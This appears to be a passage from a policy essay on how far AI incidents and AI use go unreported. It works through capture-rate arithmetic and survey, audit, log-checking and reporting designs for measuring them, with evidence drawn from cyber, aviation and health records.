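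Cyber incidents resemble AI incidents more closely, because they happen inside software and can embarrass the company that reports them. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 43 percent of businesses had identified a breach or attack in the previous twelve months. Of those businesses, 40 percent had reported the most disruptive one to someone outside the organization, often a bank or IT supplier.

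The survey lists who was told by businesses that reported their worst breach to someone other than an IT provider or parent company. Only 6 percent of these businesses told the police, and 9 percent told Action Fraud, the national reporting centre for fraud and cybercrime. At most about 37 percent told any public body, a figure that assumes no business told two. This group makes up at most 40 percent of the businesses that admitted a breach to the survey, so at most about 15 percent of all those businesses reported their worst breach to a public body, and at least 85 percent did not.

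Canada's figures are close to that. Statistics Canada found that cyber incidents affected 16 percent of businesses in 2023, and HRD's *Fewer than half of Canadian SMEs feel vulnerable to cyber attacks* reports that 13 percent of the affected businesses told the police, up from 10 percent in 2021. Wanamaker's *Profile of Canadian Businesses who Report Cybercrime to Police* reports that more than half of businesses in the 2017 survey had dealt with incidents internally instead of reporting them to the police.

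| Field | Report that should contain the event | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace injuries and illnesses, Michigan | Official survey of employers | 61–68% |
| Road injuries, Queensland | Police record | About 67% |
| Road injuries, France | Police record | About 71% |
| Cyber incidents, United Kingdom | Report to any public body | At least 85% |
| Cyber incidents, Canada | Report to police | 87% |

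The cyber rows count businesses, and the others count injuries. The cyber rows also measure mostly the last step of the reporting chain. A business can admit a breach in a survey only if it has noticed it, so more incidents are missed than these rows show.

However, a regulator may not want most of the missing cyber reports. Among UK businesses that did not report their breach, 72 percent said it was not significant enough. Most incidents were phishing attempts, and the median cost of each business's worst incident was £0. Many AI incidents are probably just as minor, so a high share of missed incidents does not by itself show that much harm is hidden.

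### Working through the chain

With illustrative values of 0.7 for detection, 0.6 for recognition, 0.8 for recording and 0.7 for disclosure, the reporting chain gives a capture rate of

**0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.235**

An instrument with these values would miss 76 percent of incidents, even though no single step loses more than 40 percent.

There is some evidence on how many incidents organizations detect. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent. Automated monitors therefore caught at most 62 percent of the known incidents, and an unknown number were never discovered. Engineers who watch for faults run these services, so an ordinary company that buys a chatbot probably detects a smaller share of its incidents. HiddenLayer (2026), which sells AI security software and so benefits from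 alarming figures, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders and found that 31 percent did not know whether their organization had experienced an AI security breach in the past year.

Nobody seems to have measured how often people recognize AI incidents, so the value of 0.6 is a guess. The hospital audits suggest it could be too high, since staff there mostly left out events they did not think of as reportable harm.

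For recording, 62 percent of UK businesses said they keep, or would keep, an internal record of a cyber incident. The higher value of 0.8 assumes that employees remember some of the incidents that nobody wrote down. Companies may also avoid keeping candid records of what went wrong because these can become evidence in a lawsuit (McGregor, 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). McGregor founded the AI Incident Database for companies to share such records, and concludes that this has not happened as he hoped. Many companies do collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as harm.

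Disclosure depends most on who is asking. In HiddenLayer's survey, 53 percent of respondents admitted to having withheld a breach report for fear of backlash. That figure would include a respondent who reported nine breaches and hid one, so it isn't the share of breaches withheld. A disclosure value of 0.7 seems reasonable for a confidential survey. For voluntary reports to an authority, the British and Canadian figures suggest a value closer to 0.15.

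The table changes one step at a time and leaves the others at their original values.

| Step | Low value | Capture rate | High value | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.4 | 13% | 0.9 | 30% |
| Recognition | 0.3 | 12% | 0.9 | 35% |
| Recording | 0.6 | 18% | 0.95 | 28% |
| Disclosure | 0.15 | 5% | 0.9 | 30% |

Even perfect disclosure would raise the capture rate only to 34 percent. The rate is 1 percent with all four steps at their low values and 69 percent with all four at their high values. A range that wide is of little use, and much of the width comes from treating very different incidents as equally likely to be captured.

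### Severe harm and diffuse harm

A delivery robot that breaks a pedestrian's leg leaves an injured person, a broken robot and probably some witnesses, while a hiring program that gives slightly lower scores to older applicants leaves nothing that any one applicant would notice. The ranges below are judgments rather than measurements, made separately for these two kinds of incident. They apply to organizations that are asked directly or have a clear duty to report.

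| | Severe, visible harm | Minor or diffuse harm |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.85–0.95 | 0.1–0.5 |
| Recognition | 0.7–0.9 | 0.2–0.5 |
| Recording | 0.9–0.95 | 0.5–0.7 |
| Disclosure | 0.6–0.9 | 0.3–0.6 |
| Captured | 32–73% | 0.3–11% |
| **Missed (judgment)** | **About 30–70%** | **About 90% to over 99%** |

The upper end for severe harm, 70 percent missed, is about what record linkage found for injuries at work and on the road. The lower end assumes better records and stronger legal duties than most companies have now. Driverless taxi companies may miss an even smaller share. The range applies only to harm that is visible as well as severe. Hospitals' incident systems captured serious harm no better than temporary harm, and a late diagnosis that nobody traces to an AI program belongs in the right-hand column even if the patient dies.

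Reports probably capture very little diffuse harm, mainly because detecting it usually requires comparing many cases, which few organizations do. This estimate would be wrong if companies routinely tested their systems' decisions for small errors and kept the results. Some banks and large developers may do this, but a typical business that uses AI probably does not.

The share of incidents missed depends on how many are severe and visible. If one incident in ten were severe and visible, and organizations reported half of these and 5 percent of the rest, they would report 9.5 percent of all incidents and miss about 90 percent. If half of all incidents were severe and visible, they would miss about 72 percent at the same reporting rates. Minor incidents greatly outnumber severe ones in most fields, so under a broad definition organizations probably fail to report more than three quarters of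 AI incidents, and 90 percent is a reasonable central guess. Under a law that covers only deaths and serious injuries, organizations should miss a smaller share of the covered incidents, because the definition excludes minor ones.

Correcting a reported total also requires removing reports that don't belong in it (the F in the chain). If 20 of 100 reports are duplicates or misdated, a capture rate of 23.5 percent implies about 340 true incidents (80/0.235) instead of 425.

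No single correction factor works for every organization. For example, a company that reports 20 genuine incidents had 40 in total if all of them were severe and it reports half of such incidents, but 400 if all of them were minor and it reports 5 percent of those.

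## Survey and reporting designs that reduce the error

No correction factor fits every organization, so a survey or reporting regime has to reduce its own errors and measure those that remain. Each design below reduces error in one part of the reporting chain, but most add a new error elsewhere.

### Short periods with a marked start

Shortening the reference period reduces forgetting, and bounding keeps people from reporting older events as if they happened within that period. *Forgetting to remember or remembering to forget* (Kjellsson, Clarke and Gerdtham, 2014) compares 6,999 people's answers about nights in hospital, collected without bounding, with Swedish registers. The question covered one, three, six or twelve months, depending on the quarter of the year in which the person was born. The table shows the results for the shortest and longest periods.

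| | One month | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Nights in the registers | 49 | 625 |
| Registered nights that people reported | 45 | 368 |
| Other nights that people reported | 73 | 150 |
| Total reported | 118 | 518 |

People asked about one month forgot almost no nights but reported more than twice the true number, though a few long stays could account for much of the excess. People asked about twelve months left out 41 percent of the nights, but they also wrongly included others, which offset more than half of that loss. Kjellsson and colleagues therefore prefer twelve months for estimating an average, even though more individual answers were wrong over that period. For comparing groups they lean towards shorter periods, because people with less schooling made more errors and the difference was largest over twelve months.

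Short periods are expensive. Suppose that incidents are rare and independent, that each firm has λ of them a month on average, and that n firms answer for T months each. The survey then covers nλT incidents on average, with a relative standard error of

**1 / √(nλT)**

Cutting T from twelve months to two therefore requires six times as many interviews for the same precision. The table assumes one incident a year for every ten firms.

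| Reference period | Firms interviewed | Expected incidents | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4,000 | 400 | 5% |
| 2 months | 4,000 | 67 | 12% |
| 2 months | 24,000 | 400 | 5% |

Switching from a twelve-month question to a two-month one may require fewer than six times as many interviews. If people forget a tenth of the incidents they still remember each month, the twelve-month question collects only 3.8 times as many true incidents, so about four times as many interviews would be enough. Fewer extra interviews are also needed if a few firms have most of the incidents, because a longer period then mostly adds incidents at the same firms. Measuring a common habit takes hardly any extra interviews, since a firm that uses AI every day will have used it in either period.

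Bounding requires at least one extra interview per respondent. The US crime survey stopped discarding its first interviews in 2006, which helped to maintain precision while controlling costs, according to RTI International. The National Academies report that the survey kept asking about the past six months because asking about twelve generally reduced the number of reported incidents by about 30 percent. But its budget did not keep up with its costs, and four cuts between 1996 and 2007 reduced the sample by about 39 percent in all.

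A survey that already returns to the same firms can bound its questions more easily. For example, the Census Bureau's AI survey could ask each firm about incidents since its last answer. A firm that skipped the last round would have no recent boundary, though, and this could happen often because the survey has a low response rate. Repeated questionnaires also tire respondents.

### Concrete lists

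Respondents make fewer errors of recognition and memory when they are given a list of specific uses or events. The best evidence for this is still the crime survey's early test of specific questions.

After a general question about AI use, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) lists 15 business functions, from making goods to legal compliance, and offers "yes", "no" and "don't know" for each. This is better than an instruction to tick all that apply, because an empty box can mean either "no" or that the respondent stopped reading. However, the questionnaire can't show how much the list adds to reported AI use, because the general question covers two weeks and the list covers six months. A firm could correctly answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. Giving the list with a two-week period to a random half of the firms would separate the effect of the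 list from the effect of the longer period.

Lists take time to answer and give firms more chances to tick "yes" by mistake. If a firm that uses no AI has a 1 percent chance of wrongly ticking each of 15 items, and the errors are independent, it has a 14 percent chance of ticking at least one. Asking which tool the firm used, and when, after each "yes" would catch many of these mistakes.

For incidents, an item such as "a chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a price or refund" is easier to answer than a question about "AI incidents". Respondents should then describe each event, including its date and any harm. Analysts can sort the descriptions by whichever legal definition they need, so respondents don't have to interpret the law. An open "other" item is still necessary, because a list helps least with failures its designers didn't foresee.

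### A second respondent

Some of the best evidence on the error from surveying only one person per organization comes from an accident in the US Census Bureau's 2010 survey of management practices. The Bureau mistakenly sent reminders to factories that had already replied, and at about 500 of them a second person filled in the form. Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2019), in *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?*, found that the two people's scores had a correlation of only 0.55 and that about 45 percent of the variation in the scores was measurement error. When they used one respondent's score to correct for errors in the other's, the estimated relationship between management and output doubled.

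If the two respondents' errors are independent and r is the correlation between their answers, averaging the answers leaves an error share of

**(1 − r) / (1 + r)**

If two respondents' answers correlate at 0.55, averaging them reduces the share of variance due to error from 45 percent to 29. Averaging doesn't remove errors that both people share. Two executives who have never heard about a support agent's chatbot will give the same wrong answer, so the second respondent should have a different job from the first. For example, Petri's *Executives Overestimate How Much Employees Use AI at Work* describes a survey by the training company Multiverse in which 59 percent of business leaders thought AI was part of employees' daily work, but only 42 percent of employees said they used it that often.

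Averaging two people's answers doesn't work for a rare event, where a single informed person may be right and everyone else wrong. Counting an incident whenever either person reports one increases the number of false reports. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 firms had one incident, that each respondent at those firms has a 25 percent chance of knowing about it, and that 2 percent of respondents at the other firms report one by mistake. Adding a second respondent at each firm raises the number of firms correctly reporting an incident from about 13 to 22, and the number wrongly reporting one from 19 to 38. A second respondent therefore makes it even more important to collect details of each event, both to reject mistakes and to recognize when two people have described the same incident. It also roughly doubles the time that each organization spends on the survey.

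### Private answers

Letting people fill in a questionnaire themselves and protecting their answers reduces social desirability bias. In the Norwegian voting experiment, removing the interviewer had a real but small effect of 1.4 percentage points. Nobody has measured this effect for companies reporting AI incidents, where fear of a lawsuit probably matters more than embarrassment in front of an interviewer.

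Confidential answers are more useful than anonymous ones because the survey office can match them with other records. List experiments also conceal individual answers, but they need much larger samples and leave no individual answer to check. The Census Bureau promises on its questionnaire that, by law, it can use answers only for statistics and can't publish them in a way that identifies the business. A regulator that can fine the company can't easily make that promise, which is a good reason to have a statistical office run the survey.

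Busy people can ignore a survey even when their answers are confidential. The Census Bureau's AI survey is voluntary, and about 10 percent of businesses responded during the second AI supplement. Its management survey, which firms were legally required to answer, had response rates of 78 and 74 percent. The surveys differ in other ways, but the gap is so large that the legal duty is probably one of the main reasons. A duty to respond may also bring in careless answers from people who would rather have ignored the questionnaire, and without an interviewer, nobody can explain a confusing definition to them.

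### Protected reports

Safety reporting in Danish aviation depended heavily on confidentiality. In 1997, freedom-of-information rules forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of safety reports, including those from pilots. A year later, the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level, according to a presentation by the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007).

In 2001 Denmark introduced a law that made it compulsory to report aviation events that may have affected safety without causing an accident. The law kept reports confidential and protected the people who filed them from prosecution based on the report. It also made breaking that confidentiality an offence, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*. After two years, flight safety reports had risen by more than 75 percent, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and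 Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN aviation agency. About a quarter of the 3,617 reports in 2002 came from air traffic control, and many of these described a type of event that previously went unreported.

Part of that increase may have been a recovery. If reports halved and then rose by 75 percent, they would still be 12 percent below where they started. This is only a possibility, because the 75 percent may not be measured from the 1998 low. The law also introduced a duty and a protection at the same time, so the totals don't show the effect of each.

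A Dutch case suggests that the threat of punishment alone can reduce reporting. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew at Schiphol airport abandoned a take-off because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and the court found them partly at fault but did not punish them. Controllers' incident reports then fell by half, according to the aviation journalist Moxon. Both the Danish and the Dutch figures come from organizations that favour protected reporting, but safety is unlikely to have improved enough to explain either fall.

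Protection reduces the authorities' power to punish, and a company could try to abuse it by reporting misconduct before anyone else does. The law can limit this by protecting the report and the person who files it, but not facts that investigators find independently. Protected channels also attract duplicates and trivial reports, and they don't show how many events still go unreported. Paul Wilson, a Eurocontrol official, told FlightGlobal that controllers probably failed to report more than ten incidents for each one they reported, but that was an opinion rather than a measurement.

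### Random audits

An audit compares reports with independent records at organizations that the auditor selects. It measures the capture rate directly, as the hospital audits did, and companies may be less willing to hide an incident if they might be audited.

Auditors need to examine many firms to estimate how often rare incidents go unreported. If they examine 100 randomly chosen firms that reported no incident and find no incidents, as many as 3 percent of such firms could still have had one, which would be 300 firms out of 10,000. Auditors also have to judge what caused the harm, and the hospital reviewers often disagreed.

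Statisticians reduce the cost of collecting accurate data with two-phase sampling, in which they collect cheap data on everyone and accurate data on a subset. *Choosing good subsamples for regression modelling* (2022) traces the method back at least to Jerzy Neyman in 1938 and describes its use in checking health records. *Optimal Multi-Wave Validation of Secondary Use Data with Outcome and Exposure Misclassification* (2021) tested it on the records of 2,012 HIV patients, which staff had already checked in full. Several designs that used the checked records for only some patients gave results reasonably close to those from the full check and led to the same clinical conclusion.

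### Checking logs at 100 firms

A survey of AI use can apply the same method to software logs. Suppose 1,000 firms answer a questionnaire and 200 say they use AI. The survey office then picks 100 of the 1,000 at random and examines their logs for the same two weeks.

| | Logs show AI use | Logs show no AI use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm answered "yes" | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Firm answered "no" | 6 | 74 | 80 |
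| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The logs show 25 users where the survey showed 20, so the ratio R is 1.25. Multiplying the full survey's count of 200 by R gives 250 firms.

To calculate the uncertainty, let y be 1 if a checked firm's logs show AI use and 0 if they don't, and let x be 1 if the firm answered "yes" and 0 if it answered "no". The differences y − Rx show how far each firm departs from the average ratio. With N firms surveyed and n checked, the standard error is approximately

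**N × √[(1 − n/N) × Σ(y − Rx)² / (n(n − 1))]**

The squared differences add up to 8.75, so the standard error is 28 firms and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 195 to 305. Without the survey, the 100 log checks would give the same estimate of 250, but with an interval from about 170 to 330. The survey answers therefore make the estimate more precise, even though some are wrong. Applying the result to all firms in the country, not just these 1,000, widens the interval to between 19 and 31 percent.

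*Counting the Uncounted* explains that what a check can estimate depends on how researchers drew the sample. If the survey office had checked only the firms that answered "yes", it would have found the one false "yes" in 20 and lowered its estimate to 190, but it would have missed the six users that had answered "no". *Two-phase validation sampling via principal components to improve efficiency in multi-model estimation* (2025) notes that checking people with extreme values often gives more precision than checking a purely random sample of the same size. The office could likewise check a larger share of the large firms, where a single respondent knows least, as long as it gives each of them less weight in the result.

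Firms also have to agree to the check. Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, surveyed 1,590 TikTok users and offered them up to $16 each for their usage data. Only 187 took part, and 107 supplied usable records. At that rate, surveying 1,000 firms would yield about 67 checks, all from volunteers. Alzheimer's researchers face a similar problem because an autopsy can confirm the diagnosis only for people who consented to one. *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample* (2025) develops methods for combining these volunteers' autopsy results with electronic health records, but the volunteers' results cannot be assumed to represent everyone else.

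### What the logs leave out

Company logs usually miss chatbots that employees use on personal accounts or their own phones, and they may record little of what happens inside a supplier's tool. If the logs in the example missed one AI-using firm in five, the true number would be about 310, just above the top of the interval. The formula accounts only for random variation in which 100 firms are chosen and treats the logs as correct.

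Logs also record actions rather than the harm they cause. A chat history can show that a program told a customer about a refund, but not that the customer bought a ticket because of it. Yang and colleagues had this problem when they tried to identify people with signs of TikTok addiction, which psychologists define by its harm rather than by hours of use. Heavy users were more likely to show such signs, but programs trained on the usage data identified people with those signs only moderately well. An incident audit therefore needs complaints, refunds or medical records as well as logs.

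Records of what an AI agent did can also disappear. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested whether capture–recapture could count the missing actions. Two programs replayed recorded agent sessions, with 316 to 353 actions in each run of the main test. Theodoro shut down and restarted the relays that carried their activity logs, so that records were actually lost. A third record showed the changes and messages that the agents left behind. A separate ledger held the true total, and on average 6.8 percent of a run's actions appeared in none of the other three records.

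The estimate treats the activity logs as one list and the end state as the other. Its 95 percent interval contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs that Theodoro analyzed. He had planned 300 runs but excluded 23 that broke the test's integrity rules, mostly because of delays that he links to the laptop sleeping or running on battery. If all 23 are counted as failures, the success rate falls to 269 of 300, or about 90 percent, and the results no longer clearly show that the method meets the study's 90 percent standard.

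The method depends on having two different kinds of record. With the activity logs alone, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outages had damaged both logs. Theodoro also simulated logs that lost records in blocks of twelve, and the share of intervals containing the true count fell from about 95 to 56 percent. It fell to 19 percent when the logs lost records a fifth more often for actions that the end state could not show. These intervals were hardly wider than before, so an auditor would have had no warning from the result.

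Dependent losses of this kind seem likely in a real incident, since a server failure could make an agent repeat a payment and also stop the log that should have recorded it. The live test used a single rig, runs of about two minutes and replayed sessions, so its success rate may not apply elsewhere. Theodoro works on a commercial AI gateway, a product that sits between agents and other software, and could benefit if companies worry more about their logs. He used nothing from that product and has published the code and data.

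When all actions pass through a gateway that numbers them, using its counter is simpler than estimating the total. But in one simulation where 5% of actions bypassed the gateway, an interval based on the counter almost never contained the true total.

### Privacy and surveillance

Reading logs can expose what employees and customers typed, including details of an illness, a complaint about a manager or a client's secrets. Checking only a random subsample of firms limits both the intrusion and the cost. If each firm has 50 employees, checking 100 of 1,000 firms affects 5,000 people rather than 50,000.

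Monitoring can also make the logs less accurate. The business advisory firm EisnerAmper (2025) found that only 41 percent of the US desk workers it surveyed told their manager or asked permission before using AI. If employers monitor more closely, some of the workers who had not done either may switch to a phone or a personal account. The logs would then show a fall in AI use even though actual use had not fallen.

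A survey office rarely needs the text of the conversations. To check a yes-or-no answer, a company could run a standard search that shows only whether any work account connected to an AI service during the two weeks. The office would receive no names or messages, and the law could forbid employers from disciplining anyone because of the check. Yang and colleagues' software similarly removed private messages and internet addresses before accepting a person's data. Auditing an incident is more intrusive because someone has to read at least the exchange that may have caused the harm.

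### A survey of AI use

The best design for a national survey builds on the Census Bureau's. It should keep the two-week reference period, because short periods miss little when the behavior is a habit, such as AI use. A second question about the past six months would identify occasional users. Both questions should list the same business functions, with "yes", "no" and "don't know" for each, so that any difference between the answers comes from the period rather than the wording. The statistical office should publish the "don't know" answers separately instead of counting them as "no".

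In firms with fewer than five employees, one respondent is enough, because that person can see most of what happens. Larger firms should supply a manager who knows which tools the company has bought and can report official use. The survey office should also select five employees at random to report their own use privately online. Five employees can't prove that a firm uses no AI, because if a tenth of the staff use it, there is a 59 percent chance that none of the five do. But combined across thousands of firms, their answers would give a good estimate of the share of workers who use AI.

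The law should keep answers confidential and require a random subset of the sampled businesses to respond. Comparing their answers with those of the volunteers would show how much nonresponse distorts the main survey, without forcing every business to take part.

Finally, the office should check logs at about 400 firms a year, with larger firms overrepresented. If errors resembled those in the example, 400 checks would reduce the margin of error from the log check to about 3 percentage points. The log check should also be compulsory, since firms that volunteered would probably have better records than others. Employees' private answers about personal accounts would cover part of what the logs miss.

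### An incident regime

A reporting system for AI incidents needs two channels, because severe and minor incidents get lost at different steps. Companies should have to report severe harm to a regulator within days. The deadline should start when they receive notice from any source, as it does for automated vehicles. If it starts only when a company decides that an incident occurred, the company has a reason to delay that decision.

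Reports of near misses and minor harm should go to a separate body that can't impose fines. Employees, customers and companies should all be able to report there, under protections like Denmark's. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, similarly recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, and having an independent agency investigate significant incidents. Such an agency can explain reported incidents, but counting unreported ones would still require random audits.

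Large developers and companies with high-risk systems should also file a return every three months, even if they have nothing to report. A missing return is then a warning sign, and each return covers only the period since the previous one. Each return should go through a fixed list of incident types and give the dates when each incident happened and when the company discovered it. It should also state how much people used the system, so that the regulator can tell whether a rise in incidents simply reflects more use. Exempting small businesses would keep the cost reasonable, but their incidents would then be reported only through the protected channel.

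The law should require these companies to keep activity logs and a separate record of what their systems changed, stored so that one failure can't destroy both. The fine for not keeping them should be at least as large as the fine for not reporting an incident. Otherwise a company could save money by not keeping the records that would reveal incidents it has to report.

Each year, auditors should draw a random sample of AI systems, oversampling those that are widely used or can do serious damage. They should look for harm in logs, complaints and outside records, then check whether the company reported it. Finding about 300 qualifying incidents would let them estimate the overall capture rate (the share of such incidents that companies report) to within roughly 6 percentage points, provided that the incidents came from many different systems. The regulator should publish separate capture rates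 for severe and minor harm next to the raw counts. If reports rose from 200 to 300 while the capture rate rose from 20 to 40 percent, the estimated number of incidents would have fallen from 1,000 to 750.
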